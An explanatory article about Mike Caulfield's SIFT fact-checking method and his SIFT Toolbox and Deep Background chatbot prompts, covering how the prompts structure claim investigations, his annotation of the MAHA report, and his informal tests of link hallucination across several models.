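# Mike Caulfield's SIFT Toolbox and Deep Background prompts for checking claims with chatbots

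## The SIFT method and why Caulfield took it to chatbots

Mike Caulfield is an educator who works on information literacy, the skill of finding information and judging how much to trust it. He is best known for SIFT, a four-step routine for checking things people see online. In 2025 he published a prompt, a set of written instructions of about 3,300 words, that makes a chatbot with web search investigate a claim. A user pastes it into Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, adds something seen on social media, and gets back tables of facts, errors and sources. Caulfield first called the prompt SIFT Toolbox and later Deep Background.

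### The four moves

Caulfield drafted a free textbook over the Christmas vacation of 2016 and published it in early 2017 as *Web Literacy for Student Fact-Checkers*. It taught students "four moves and a habit." The moves were to check whether someone had already fact-checked the claim, go upstream to the original source, read laterally, and circle back when they got lost. The habit was to check their emotions before engaging with a claim.

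Two years of teaching led Caulfield to reword the moves in *Introducing SIFT, a Four Moves Acronym* (2019). He merged the habit with the circling back, because he had decided they were the same thing, and gave the moves their final form: Stop, Investigate the source, Find better coverage, and Trace claims, quotes and media back to the original context.

At the Stop step, before judging whether a claim is true, readers ask themselves "Do I know what I'm looking at?", as Caulfield explained to Young (2023) in *How to Help Students Avoid Getting Duped Online*. They may, for example, have mistaken a partisan blog for a local newspaper. Investigating the source then takes about a minute and is meant only to find out who is talking. In *SIFT (The Four Moves)*, Caulfield gives the example of a video on the benefits of milk made by the dairy industry. The industry may still be right, but viewers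 should know that it made the video.

Finding better coverage means setting the original source aside and looking for other reporting on the claim. If the Save the Koalas Foundation announces that koalas have just gone extinct, it may be best to ignore the foundation and see what trusted reporters or most experts say. Tracing is for material that arrives secondhand. If someone on TikTok says that The New York Times reported something, the viewer finds the Times article. Caulfield used to call the mistake of skipping this step "fact-checking the mailman", as he recalls in *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*. It is like getting an anonymous flyer about oil profits in the mail and running after the mail carrier to ask how much he knows about oil economics.

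Most of SIFT rests on lateral reading, which means judging a source by leaving it and seeing what others say about it. *Legal Research Text Review* (2024), from the law librarians' group RIPS-SIS, describes this as "using the web to verify the web." Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew had documented the practice among professional fact-checkers in research at Stanford, and Caulfield turned it into small, quick techniques. For instance, to find out what an unfamiliar site is, a student types its address and the word "wikipedia" into a search engine, as in "aclu.org wikipedia."

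The rival approach was the checklist. The best-known one, the CRAAP test, has students rate a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Caulfield objects that checklists give people a lot to think about but very little to do. In *SIFT for AI* he criticizes a Facebook-sponsored example, "E.S.C.A.P.E. Junk News," which has four or five questions under each of its six letters. He thinks students reason well enough once they have some information, and go wrong by starting to reason before they have it. In the podcast episode *Deep Background*, he told Stachowiak about matching students' answers from before and after a course and deciding he must have scrambled the spreadsheet, because the same student had given one answer that showed no idea of the subject and another that sounded like a graduate seminar.

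That account comes from the man who designed the course, and the published evidence is more mixed. Caulfield lists several problems on his project page for *SIFT*. People who search on a topic where low-quality sites dominate the results can come away believing a falsehood more firmly. When Pimentel, Richey and colleagues (2025) studied teacher-led training for seventh and eighth graders, performance barely improved or got worse, because students grew more skeptical of all news, including true stories. Nobody knows how long the gains last. Caulfield partly answers these problems by saying that some experimenters tested a few minutes' exposure to a graphic, whereas the best courses he has seen took about seven hours and included a lot of practice. Despite the mixed evidence, he says SIFT is now one of the two main ways that US universities teach information literacy.

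In November 2023 he and Wineburg published *Verified*, a book that presents the method to general readers. In the first chapter they say that getting context on a source can take as little as thirty seconds. They also argue for "critical ignoring." A student who comes across Holocaust denial, for example, should look up the author, which shows almost at once that spending an hour following the argument would be a waste.

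### True facts, missing context

Caulfield's view of misinformation shaped the prompts more than anything else did. He told Panke, in *AI is less like programming and more like spreadsheets*, that most misinformation presents real facts as evidence for claims they could not support if the audience knew the full context. The platforms more or less dealt with the fake local news sites of 2017, which ran the story that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump, but by his account "miscontextualized" facts have multiplied since.

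One of his examples is a photograph taken in Germany in 2011 that circulates as a recent picture from the United States. The photograph is genuine, so checking only whether it is real doesn't help the viewer. The viewer needs the date, the place and the original caption, which SIFT tells people to find. Caulfield gives no count to back up "most," and his sense of the proportions comes from years of collecting examples for classes. But his argument requires only that such cases are common and that a ruling of true or false handles them badly.

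The prompts therefore aim to put claims in context. "Others have called this a fact-checking prompt," Caulfield writes of Deep Background in *Experiments in grounded exploration*, his list of projects, but he prefers "contextualization prompt." He was not always strict about this distinction. He announced the free version as the world's best AI fact-checking tool, and the first version ended its reports with a verdict. He later removed a verdict section because he saw people fixating on it.

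### From "junk" to scaffolded search

Caulfield and Wineburg sent the final pages of *Verified* to their publisher a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They begged for room to cover it and got a six-page postscript. When Caulfield tried ChatGPT on his standard verification tests, it got every one wrong, and he called it "junk."

The failures he describes are mundane. He told Stachowiak that people do not often ask how many rocks to eat, but they do ask where to vote, and the early chatbots guessed. Sometimes they gave the polling place from four years before, or another state's identification rules.

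These errors follow from how a language model works when it relies only on its training. Developers train the model on a vast body of text that stops at some date, and the model then answers by producing words likely to follow the question. When asked Caulfield's example question, which is to give three reasons for the decline of the Roman Empire, the model looks nothing up and draws on patterns in what people have written about Rome, about decline and about lists of three. The answer may be passable because so many people have written about Rome. The model has no such body of writing to draw on for a polling place that moved last spring.

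In October 2023 he was still telling Young that ChatGPT resembled a phone's autocomplete, and that people were mistaken to hope it would let a novice perform like an expert, since only an expert could see which of its answers were wrong. Because ChatGPT let anyone produce footnotes and a scholarly tone, these had also become worthless as signs of quality, which he took as another reason to read laterally.

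Around the same time, or perhaps a little later, Caulfield noticed that the models, though poor on facts, could produce a fair simulation of an argument, with its parts in the right places. He insists on the word "simulation" because he does not believe that the models think, and he says that giving orders to machines that did would be an ethical problem. Still, teachers use simulations all the time, and a student can react to a simulated argument.

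This remained a sideline until October 2024, when Caulfield gave a keynote, badly by his own account, at a conference run by Plymouth State University. He wanted to talk about search, but the audience wanted to know what "SIFT for AI" looked like. Audiences had been asking since 2022, and his usual answer was that the SIFT for AI is SIFT. On the flight home he gave in and decided to work on AI seriously and, if it turned out to be useless, to tell people exactly why.

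Web search kept chatbots from being useless for checking claims. When a chatbot can search, the model turns the user's question into queries, software fetches the pages, and their text is added to the model's input along with the question. The model still produces likely words, but it now has documents to draw on and can link to them. It may misread a page or choose a poor one. In the voter's case, though, the current address is on an official website, where the chatbot can find it, and anyone who doubts the answer can follow the link to check.

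Caulfield had taught search for about fifteen years. He says most people never master it, and many freeze because they can't think of a keyword. So he tried combining search with a chatbot by having the model simulate reasoning about search results. It could summarize what different groups of scientists held, or compare industry-funded studies with the rest. He found that it did this better than the average person, and that it sometimes reached answers he would have missed. He gave no head-to-head numbers, so this is a practitioner's impression, though he had been hard to impress.

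He calls the combination "scaffolded search," in which the user searches and the AI helps with the difficult parts, going through the results and summarizing them. The term comes from teaching, where scaffolding means helping with the parts of a task a learner can't yet manage, then withdrawing that help as the learner improves. Caulfield concedes that the same help can turn into "cognitive offloading," in which the machine does the work and the student learns nothing. He thinks the structure of the interaction determines whether the help becomes scaffolding or offloading.

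Caulfield told Stachowiak that chatbots were excellent at finding better coverage, and users can paste in a whole claim instead of thinking of keywords. Chatbots were weaker at tracing, another SIFT move. Caulfield could follow a historical photograph back to the Getty archive much faster by hand than a chatbot could, partly because the models were not great at recognizing images and partly because they are not naturally suited to tracking where information came from.

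Caulfield had warned that these tools suit experts and mislead novices, but he had now built one with students in mind. Part of his answer to Panke is that the prompt works because it draws on ten years of his own theory and teaching about context, so the instructions supply some of the expertise that a novice lacks. That seems right, but they do not give the novice an expert's ability to spot a wrong answer, so his warning still applies, though less strongly.

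### Toulmin analysis and the Toulminator

Caulfield's first public tool used the chatbot ability he had noticed first, which was simulating an argument. It was based on a scheme that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin set out in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Hitchcock and Verheij (2006) explain its core as a conversation with a doubter. You make a claim. The doubter asks what you base it on, and you give facts, which Toulmin called data and later grounds. The doubter then asks how you get from those facts to that claim. You answer with a warrant, a general statement that facts of this sort entitle a person to draw conclusions of that sort.

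The sentence "Ann's bedroom is on fire, because smoke is pouring out of it," adapted from CGU's handout *Toulmin Method for Argument Development & Revision* (2021), illustrates three parts of Toulmin's scheme. The claim is that the bedroom is on fire, the grounds are the smoke, and the unstated warrant is that smoke is a primary sign of fire. *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) describes three more parts: backing for the warrant, a qualifier such as "probably," and possible rebuttals. In this example, a rebuttal might be that Ann owns a smoke machine.

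Toulmin's scheme closely fits Caulfield's account of misinformation. In the case of the German photograph, the grounds are fine, since the photograph is real. The error is in the unstated warrant, that a picture with this caption shows the United States in 2023. People seldom question an unstated warrant, and much of the purpose of Toulmin analysis is to make it explicit.

In January 2025 Caulfield built a custom GPT to do this automatically. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT with stored instructions that its maker can share by link. He first called it Toulminator and later Well-Grounded. A user pastes in a social media post or uploads a screenshot, and the chatbot states the implied warrant, assesses how well the evidence supports it and points out weak spots. Caulfield argued in *How to use the Well-Grounded AI Argument Analyzer* that modeling reasoning for students this way was a better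 use of AI in education than tutoring chatbots, and said he was looking for a grant to prove it.

Toulmin analysis alone can't establish whether smoke is really coming out of Ann's bedroom; someone has to go and look. The next prompt kept a Toulmin framework among its instructions and also told the chatbot to run searches.

### One prompt, two names

That prompt was SIFT Toolbox, whose development Caulfield dates to March 2025. By March 27, his video *My Fact-Checking Toolset for Claude (now with search!)* (2025) was online. In it, he used Claude's new search function to put a historical artifact in context. He developed the prompt through about six months of experiments on evenings and weekends, then shared its full text for free in *SIFT Toolbox for Claude Released*, asking only for credit. Users needed a $20 subscription to Claude to run it as he intended.

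Caulfield first used the name Deep Background for a shorter version of the prompt. ChatGPT limits the length of a custom GPT's instructions, so he spent four hours cutting the text from about 3,300 words to 1,100, as he recounts in *Deep Background GPT Released*. The identifier in the tool's link, if read as a timestamp, gives 16 June 2025, which fits his use of Deep Background that month to check fifty claims in the federal "Make America Healthy Again" report. He then used the name for the full-length prompt too. Caulfield treats all the versions as a single prompt that has had "a couple of names," and his project list puts Deep Background under March 2025, before it was called that.

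| Date | Name | Form |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Toulminator, later Well-Grounded | Custom GPT for analyzing arguments; a forerunner |
| March 2025 | SIFT Toolbox | Full-length prompt, written for Claude 3.7 |
| Mid-June 2025 | Deep Background | Shortened prompt, free as a custom GPT |
| Later in 2025 | Deep Background | Full-length prompt under the new name, for paid Claude and ChatGPT 5 |

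## How the instructions make a chatbot investigate a claim

SIFT Toolbox is a plain-English document with no program code. When a user pastes it into a chat, the text becomes part of the model's input, along with the user's question. It guides what the chatbot searches for and how it writes up the results, but doesn't change the model itself. Caulfield told Panke that it is "like an assignment for an LLM" (large language model). He said programmers want the same behavior every time, while teachers think about all the ways people can misunderstand instructions and try to prevent those misunderstandings. He takes the teacher's approach in his own instructions, specifying the order of the parts, the headings of every table, and even an en dash instead of a hyphen in "1–5."

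The first public version of the prompt was a little under 2,000 words long, and Caulfield put it at about 12,000 characters. By June 2025 he had expanded it to 3,300 words. One claim he likes to run through the prompt is that chess lessons help children in their other school subjects. He saw the claim in a story in *Education Week*, a US newspaper about schools.

### From a pasted claim to a seven-part answer

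Before checking anything, the chatbot offers a numbered list of options based on what the user might want to know about the text or screenshot. For the chess story, the options might be to check the main claim, find the studies behind it, or see what critics have said.

If the user asks for a check, the chatbot answers in seven parts, always in the same order. It starts with two tables, one for the statements that are correct, with clarifications, and one for the errors, with the accurate information beside each. Every row gets a credibility score from 1 to 5. To fill in the tables, the chatbot has to break the claim into pieces, which helps with the kind of misinformation that worries Caulfield most, where the individual facts are real. The chess story might be right about how many schools teach chess but wrong about what the lessons do for math, and those two statements would go in different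 tables.

The third part is a short list of the most serious corrections, and the fourth is a table that rates the sources. The fifth is a revised summary of two or three paragraphs, which restates the original claim accurately, with links, and leaves out any speculation that no reliable source supports. The sixth is the verdict, a paragraph with a ruling in bold such as "False" or "Mostly True." The last part is a research tip, which has to be about method so that it might also help with the next claim.

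The order probably also matters because a language model writes from beginning to end, and whatever it has written becomes part of its input. A verdict in sixth place can therefore draw on the five parts of evidence before it. If the verdict came first, the model might write the other parts to support it.

All this is a lot to read, and Caulfield tells users they can skip to the revised summary. He makes the chatbot "show its work" so that people can check it, but lets them decide how much to check.

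### Sorting and scoring the evidence

Caulfield also has the chatbot label each piece of evidence as one of six types. Each type raises its own question about whether to believe the evidence. The table uses invented examples to show what each type could look like in the chess case.

| Evidence type | Question it raises | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Is it real, and has anyone altered it? | A school's own record of its test scores |
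| Personal testimony | Was this person there, and are they a reliable witness? | A teacher who saw chess players get better at math |
| Statistics | Are the numbers accurate, and do they come from a suitable method? | The gap in average grades between chess players and other pupils |
| Analysis | Does this person know the field, and have they been careful with the truth before? | A psychologist's review of the research |
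| Reporting | Does the outlet follow professional standards and know how to verify things? | The *Education Week* story |
| Common knowledge | Do people already agree on this? | "Chess takes concentration" |

A label only identifies what kind of evidence a claim has, even if that evidence is weak, so that the user knows what to ask about it. For the teacher in the table, the user can ask whether one person in one classroom could tell that chess was the cause.

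The chatbot uses the types in a Toulmin analysis, in which it looks for the claim's unstated assumptions and possible rebuttals. Suppose the evidence is that chess club members get better math grades. The statistic may be accurate, but the unstated assumption is that chess made the difference. An obvious rebuttal is that children who are already good at math are more likely to join a chess club.

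The instructions score sources more crudely, by type. Original documents and official records get a 5, period photographs of known origin a 4 or 5, and news reports from the time a 4. Scholarly research gets a 3 or 4, and memoirs and later interviews get a 2 or 3. Uncorroborated social media posts get a 1 or 2, although Caulfield adds that they can be excellent evidence of what people are saying about a subject.

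This scale suits claims about historical events, images and artifacts, which the first lines of the prompt are about. It fits the chess claim badly, because establishing whether chess lessons raise math scores takes research, not an original document, and research can't score above 4. Caulfield's second list rates sources by kind and gives academic sources a 4 or 5, so the same journal article could earn a 3 from one list and a 5 from the other. He gives no rule for combining the scores, so it is best to treat them as rough labels rather than measurements.

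### Rules for contradictions and images

When sources contradict each other, the chatbot has to acknowledge it. It favors primary sources over secondary ones if their meaning is clear, gives prominence to sources close in time to the event, and considers each source's possible biases. If the evidence is still inconclusive, it chooses the position with the most support. This last rule encourages the chatbot to give an answer even when it might be better to say that nobody knows.

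Caulfield tells the chatbot to include several perspectives on controversial topics, but only where credible sources support them. It should avoid political positions but still tell the truth. It should mark state-controlled media with an asterisk and note that they are not reliable on anything touching the controlling state's national interests. Public funding alone is not a reason for the asterisk.

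For images, the chatbot first describes what is visible without interpreting it, and says when it can't make something out. It then searches photo archives such as Getty, Alamy and the Library of Congress for a copy with a professional caption. It also looks for signs of manipulation and for clues in the clothing or technology. If it finds a match, it links to the match and encourages the user to compare the two pictures by eye, which is a sensible precaution because a person can often see at a glance whether two photographs are the same. But Caulfield warned from the start that the prompt was not an image tester. Most of his sample images were screenshots of text, which he found easier to paste in than the text itself.

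### The sources table and "another round"

The seven-part answer gives the chatbot's assessment. The user can then ask for a sources table to see who disagrees with whom. The first time, the chatbot proposes four searches, lets the user pick or change them, and uses the answer to guide later searches. It can also search in other languages. It then looks for conflicting sources and lists each one with its position and a link. Other columns cover the source's reliability and how specific it is, such as whether it gives a date, place or reference. Specificity matters because a reader can check an article that names the school and the test, but not one that only cites "studies".

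In *How structuring AI-assisted search as a "narrated exploration" got better answers*, Caulfield says he wants chatbots to act less like the *Star Trek* computer and more like the Memex, a machine Vannevar Bush imagined in 1945 for following links between documents. He wants them to summarize and link to the conversation around a claim.

The first set of searches may still be one-sided. Search engines tend to return pages that match the words of the query, so a search for "benefits of chess for math" will mostly find pages about benefits. The chatbot builds its summary from those pages, so the report has the same slant.

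The command "another round" is meant to correct this. The chatbot searches again, tries to find one source that goes against the majority view, one that agrees with it, and one that gives a completely different answer, and adds them to the table. Caulfield later told the chatbot that individual searches could be biased as long as the whole set brought up a range of views. For example, it could search for both "MMT true" and "MMT false" to check claims about modern monetary theory, an economic doctrine. By the time he spoke to Panke, he had the chatbot plan a few searches, consider how they might be biased, and revise them before running them.

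Looking for a dissenting source can give fringe views too much weight, because someone on the internet denies almost any claim and the table gives an unreliable source as much space as a reliable one. The reliability column helps, and so does the phrase "if possible," which lets the chatbot answer without a dissenter. Caulfield later added that the chatbot should note when low-quality sources say one thing and high-quality sources another. He gave Stachowiak the example of a comet that some popular sources described as alien technology, while scientific sources were pretty clear that it was a comet.

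However, that pattern can only appear if good sources exist. *SIFT* lists lateral reading as something that can backfire when poor sites dominate the results, and in that case a second round may just bring up more poor sites.

To explain why he thinks the second round helps, Caulfield compares searching to picking berries, an image he credits loosely to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. If someone gathers evidence for two opposite claims, and good evidence stays easy to find for one but gets scarcer and worse for the other, that is a reason to stop looking and lean toward the first. He also borrows from research on how people catch a ball. They keep their gaze at a fixed angle and run forward or back as the ball moves, without calculating where it will land. Similarly, a searcher never has all the information but can watch which way the evidence moves as more of it comes in.

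Caulfield tried this on the claim that five walnuts a day improve memory. The first round mostly found individual research results, and the second brought up who had paid for the research. He notes that funding doesn't make a finding false. But the deeper search had turned up a new reason for doubt and no unexpected support. In a case about the snow in *The Wizard of Oz*, the second round pointed toward the opposite conclusion from the first.

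Caulfield could spot these shifts himself, but he knew from teaching search that other people would find this hard. So he added a "post-round update," in which the chatbot states what new information it found and whether that changes its assessment. If it found nothing new, it has to say that it mostly repeated the earlier searches.

Caulfield designed the second round to test the first, and he told Stachowiak that his reaction to it surprised him. When the chatbot reported that a deeper look had revealed "some concerning information," he felt relief. He found the answer easier to take in, perhaps even easier than if the chatbot had got everything right the first time. He said people experience searching for information as a journey, and getting a complete answer at once cuts it short. That may be true for him, but a student in a hurry might prefer the complete answer.

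### The chess claim in practice

Caulfield demonstrated the whole routine on the chess claim in June 2025, using the free Deep Background GPT with OpenAI's o3 model. In this version, the chatbot starts checking a claim as soon as the user types it. It lists the facts behind common assumptions about chess and schoolwork, with links. It then lists possible errors and the sources that conflict with the claim, and writes the summaries.

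The user next types "another round," and the chatbot reports whether the further sources changed its assessment or only reinforced it. Panke suggests asking for the sources table at this point. The last command, "context report," produces a short summary of what was worth noting. The first public prompt had no separate instructions for this command, though "Context Report" was part of its title. Its section on images describes a good summary as one that starts with where the thing came from, covers how people have reacted to it, adds the context they need for a better-informed reaction, and suggests where to look or what to do next.

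Caulfield told Panke he had thought the chess claim was "fully garbage," because far transfer, in which learning one skill improves performance in a very different one, is extremely rare. On the narrow question, the chatbot reported that the research did not support the claim.

After the first release, Caulfield added a "Potential leads" section to Deep Background, which points to related matters worth following up. In that section, the chatbot noted promising effects of chess on children's self-worth and self-efficacy, their belief that they can succeed at things. Caulfield decided he had been looking at the subject too narrowly, because benefits other than higher trigonometry scores matter too. He says composition instructors like the tool because it helps students see that their first question is not very interesting and points them to real debates.

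The "promising" effects on self-worth are only a lead. They may disappear in a better study, and someone defending a school's chess program could quote them as if they were established. Still, Caulfield came away with a better question, even though he was as sure of his answer as anyone is likely to be.

### Why the verdict went

A reader who stopped at "Mostly False" would have missed the part about self-worth. The first SIFT Toolbox gave its ruling under the heading "Verdict." By June 2025 the ruling had become "what a fact-checker might say," which sounded more tentative. Caulfield then dropped that too because people were fixating on it, and told Panke that he valued perspective most in the tool. He made the change between the GPT's release in June and October 2, 2025, when Stachowiak published a podcast page that already listed the interview.

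The removal brought the prompt closer to its stated purpose. In *Projects*, Caulfield describes Deep Background as modeling a research assistant that helps students investigate and leaves the conclusions to them. But he still lists verified facts and corrections among its outputs, so the chatbot still labels individual statements as right or wrong. Students can copy that table, although they no longer get a one-word answer to the whole claim.

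### Where SIFT carries over, and the cut to 1,100 words

Some of SIFT's four moves carry over to a chatbot better than others. The user still has to do the stopping. Stachowiak pointed out to Caulfield that no prompt can control a user's feelings, and that anyone who pastes in a claim has already stopped. When Stachowiak notices a strong reaction to a claim, the habit is to set the claim aside and run it through Deep Background later at a computer.

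The chatbot is good at investigating sources, which the prompt has it do through a reliability table, and best at finding better coverage. Caulfield said that with the right prompt, AI found a broader set of relevant sources. Most of the features in his instructions help it find better coverage, including the sources table and "another round."

Chatbots are weakest at tracing, especially with photographs. Tracing a photograph requires finding one particular record that names the photographer, the date and the place, but chatbots tend to search broadly instead. Caulfield thought they still did better than many untrained people. His archive searches and his request that users compare pictures by eye seem meant to make up for this weakness.

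Caulfield removed every instruction about analyzing images when he cut the prompt to 1,100 words to fit a custom GPT. He kept the fact and error tables, the corrections, the revised summary and the typed commands. The GPT could still read the words in a screenshot, but it would no longer look for the source of a picture. Caulfield wrote that he was "still mourning" what he had taken out and that he vastly preferred how the prompt ran on Claude, but he doubted that anyone new to the prompt would notice the difference.

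He is probably right about claims like the one about chess. But a user checking the 2011 photograph from Germany would notice, because the free version had no instructions for finding out when and where a photograph was taken.

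## Published investigations and tests of accuracy

Caulfield's largest published investigation was of a US government report. In May 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, released the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on chronic disease in children. The 73-page report cited 522 studies. Reporters at the news outlet NOTUS found that seven of the studies did not exist and that the report misinterpreted several others, according to Freedman's *RFK Jr.'s 'MAHA report' revealed to have cited studies that don't exist*. In one case, the report cited a study of college students as evidence about children's sleep. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues." By May 30 an updated version had replaced the fake sources with real ones, according to Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*.

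Anyone can catch an invented study by trying to find it, but it takes longer to notice that a real study doesn't support the sentence citing it. Caulfield had built his prompt for something closer to this second problem.

### Over 50 claims in a long weekend

On June 8, 2025, Caulfield published *Annotating the "MAHA report" with AI*. It covers only the report's introduction, pages 7 to 19, and annotates over 50 claims. Readers can click color-coded passages in the report's text to open a context report about each claim.

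He ran the prompt with a "human in the loop," taking part in each investigation instead of leaving the chatbot to process the whole document. This took about 20 minutes a claim on average, or roughly 17 hours for 50 claims, and he said it had been "a very long weekend." He had no funding or institutional backing.

Caulfield warned readers that he had checked the output "only in the briefest way," generally for less than 15 minutes a claim, which is not long for a disputed medical study. He asked them to treat the context reports as a first pass, and to check all the facts themselves if a mistake would have serious consequences.

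Caulfield said that many of the annotations only add context, so their number is not a count of errors. Journalists usually pick the claims that look wrong, whereas he wanted to see what happens when someone can check nearly everything. The introduction contains many claims that need context. For example, it states that autism affects 1 in 31 children by age eight and affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 in 1960. Both figures come with references, but comparing them means little unless the reader knows how doctors defined autism, and how hard they looked for it, in each period.

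The project is good evidence that one person with a chatbot can cover a lot of material quickly. It is much weaker evidence about accuracy, because Caulfield did not publish a count of the mistakes he found in the chatbot's work.

### A claim about ADHD drugs

He documented one MAHA claim much more fully in *Differences in link hallucination and source comprehension across different large language models*. The MAHA report stated that the only long-term trial of stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) found benefits at 14 months that were gone by three years. This refers to a real trial, known as the MTA study.

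Researchers randomly assigned schoolchildren with ADHD to four groups. One took stimulants in higher doses under close medical supervision, one had behavioral therapy, and one had both. The fourth got the usual care in their community, which for most also meant stimulants, but in smaller doses and without anyone checking that they took them. After 14 months, supervised medication had worked best. The researchers then withdrew the extra support and only followed the children. The medication group was still ahead at 24 months, but by 36 months its lead had disappeared, as had the difference in how regularly the groups took their pills.

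Caulfield compares this to a study of stretching for hip pain in which half the patients have a personal trainer for 14 months. Those patients stretch more and hurt less. Two years after the trainers leave, both groups stretch equally often and have equal pain. This wouldn't show that stretching stops working after 14 months. Caulfield considers it unclear whether stimulants help in the long run, partly because nobody can run a ten-year randomized trial. He objects that the MAHA report presented a 14-month trial as a three-year one that had proved a negative.

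He first tested whether chatbots would detect this without his prompt. He gave them a screenshot of the passage and its references, and asked whether the cited study supported the claim. Three Claude models failed, and none visibly searched the web even though he had turned search on. Google's Gemini 2.5 also failed, and wrote its answer as a press release from Washington. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 restated the paragraph. GPT-4.1 searched when he told it to, then agreed with the claim and cited a paper on children's growth. Only OpenAI's o3 did fairly well. It explained that families had started, stopped and switched treatments after the trial, but it got one point wrong and missed that the groups had ended up taking similar amounts of medication.

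### Counting bad links

Caulfield then loaded SIFT Toolbox into four models and ran the same script on each, so that his familiarity with Claude would not give it an advantage. The script included the opening question, a sources table, two uses of "another round," a second table, a context report and "read the room," a command to identify the majority, minority and fringe views on a question.

The context report could earn 150 points, 50 for each of three observations:

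- Most researchers would say the follow-ups can't show whether the medication works.
- By the time of the follow-ups, the original groups no longer matched who was taking medication.
- Opponents of ADHD medication often misrepresent the study.

Caulfield then clicked every link and deducted 20 points for each hallucinated one, so eight would reduce a perfect score to zero. He counted a link as hallucinated if it didn't work or opened something other than what the chatbot had described.

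| Model | Points for the answer | Bad links | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 150 | 0 | 150, on a shortened script |
| Gemini 2.5 | 100 | 9 | −80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50 | 7 | −90 |

Claude reached its chat length limit, so Caulfield had to skip the extra rounds and gave its score an asterisk. He still thought it had probably written the best summary and found the best set of sources.

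At least one of the bad links was for a real source. Gemini cited an existing psychology paper, but the link opened a paper on dentistry. Caulfield didn't check how many of the documents were also made up, because that would have taken far too long.

Gemini's errors also became more frequent as the session went on. Its first ten or so links were fine, then an occasional one was bad, and by the end it was inventing about half of the new ones. Caulfield had seen this happen repeatedly. The pattern misleads even conscientious users, because someone who opened the first five links would decide that the chatbot could be trusted. The prompt makes the problem worse by repeatedly asking for more sources. Caulfield worried that his demand for a link behind every statement was "pushing some of these systems to the breaking point," and invited readers to fix the prompt if it was to blame.

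SIFT Toolbox clearly helped on this one claim. Claude Sonnet 4 had failed without it. With it, Claude stated in its first reply that the trial had lasted 14 months and that the follow-ups were only observational. But the prompt also made Claude search, which it had not visibly done before, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from searching and how much from the tables and the Toulmin analysis. A one-line instruction to search might have produced some of the same improvement, though that instruction didn't help GPT-4.1.

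The choice of model mattered at least as much, since o3 had identified most of the problem without special instructions. Caulfield also noticed that the models with more bad links gave worse answers. That's plausible, but four models and one claim are not enough to establish it. He wrote the rubric and graded the answers himself, and later regretted not taking off points for misleading statements.

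### What "non-hallucinating" meant

These results fit Caulfield's advice to users. When he released SIFT Toolbox for Claude, he cautioned that GPT-4.5 often failed to follow the format and invented links. On the MAHA page he recommended Claude Sonnet 3.7 or 4, said that o3 also ran the prompt fairly well, and advised against all other models because they hallucinated links. For the free Deep Background GPT he insisted on o3. He wrote in capital letters that any other model would raise the error rate from "something very low to something substantial," and said the output on GPT-4o was "an absolute mess." Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so his recommendations are out of date.

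Caulfield announced the GPT as "(largely) non-hallucinating." He explained in a footnote that "non-hallucinating" meant the chatbot did not make things up, and that the term did not cover confusing or misinterpreting things. He added "largely" because he could vouch only for his own tests, and "past performance is no guarantee of future results."

The distinction is fair, but a reader who skips the footnote could easily take the phrase to mean "accurate." When the Claude models agreed that the ADHD trial showed only short-term benefits, they accepted a misleading description of a real trial but did not make up a study or a finding. Caulfield's definition of hallucination excludes this kind of mistake, though he thinks most misinformation depends on it.

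### Asbestos snow and a credit card of plastic

The log *Was the snow in Wizard of Oz 100% asbestos?* (2025) contains another wrong answer with nothing made up. In a session with Claude 3.7 on May 4, the user uploaded a tweet claiming that the snow that falls on Dorothy in the poppy field was "100% asbestos."

Claude's first answer was "Partly True." It listed the use of asbestos in the scene as a verified fact, with the top confidence score, 5 out of 5. It objected only to the "100%," on the grounds that multiple reliable sources described a mixture of asbestos and other materials, such as foam.

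The sources table made this look less well supported. Only one of its ten entries, from a website about asbestos disease, described a mixture. The sources for "100%" were mostly entertainment sites and a law firm that handles asbestos cases. The fact-checking site Snopes had not found enough detail to give a rating. Claude wrote that none of the sources cited studio records or interviews with the crew, so they could all have been repeating one another.

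Then the user typed "another round," and Claude found a History.com article by William Stillman, a historian of the film. Stillman reported that the MGM makeup artist Charles Schram remembered the snow as crushed gypsum, a mineral used in plaster. Schram had good reason to remember it, because he had to pick it out of Judy Garland's and Bert Lahr's wigs. Claude now treated the asbestos story as a popular error that websites had copied from each other. It noted that the Scarecrow's costume did contain asbestos, which may have made the story about the snow easier to believe.

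The second conclusion is probably right. CTRL-F's *Check the Claim*, a media-literacy lesson on asbestos snow, also says that the film's snow was most likely gypsum, although it may rely on the same recollection. But Claude again sounded too sure. It gave Stillman's article 5 out of 5, while Caulfield's instructions give later interviews and memoirs only a 2 or 3. The log best shows the danger of stopping early, since someone who read only the first answer, with its tables and perfect confidence score, would have been misinformed.

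Caulfield has also published a log on the claim that people eat a credit card's worth of plastic every week. The main difficulty in checking it is the order of the studies. The claim comes from a 2019 study for the World Wildlife Fund, in which researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia estimated that people might consume up to 5 grams a week. The Calgary Journal (2026) reports that research published in 2021 put the average at about 4 micrograms, less than a millionth of that amount. At that rate, eating one credit card would take about 24,000 years. In *Media's role in shaping perceptions about plastic pollution*, Henderson (2023) also puts the weekly amount at less than a grain of salt.

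A chatbot that collects sources without checking their dates could present these as two sides of a debate, or choose the larger number because more websites repeat it. Dates can also mislead. The New York Post's credit card story named a 2021 study as its source, so a quick search can turn up two papers from that year with very different answers. KCEN-TV checked the Post's headline and found that it left out the wide range the researchers had calculated. The headline dropped "up to" from "up to 5 grams," which removed most of the uncertainty.

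### A thousand prompts and no published test set

Published logs are examples, and people tend to publish their more interesting ones. Caulfield also did a lot of testing that he did not publish. By the time he released SIFT Toolbox, he had run almost 1,000 prompts and checked every line of the output for about 150 of them. He had tried the summaries on more than 500 items and judged them better than the alternatives in accuracy and provenance. After adding the post-round update, he reran about 200 of his favorite prompts. He later wrote that in thousands of tests he had never seen Claude invent a link.

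This is more work than most people do before sharing a prompt. But he did not publish the test items, the number of errors he found in the 150 outputs or the scores of the alternatives, so nobody else can repeat the comparison.

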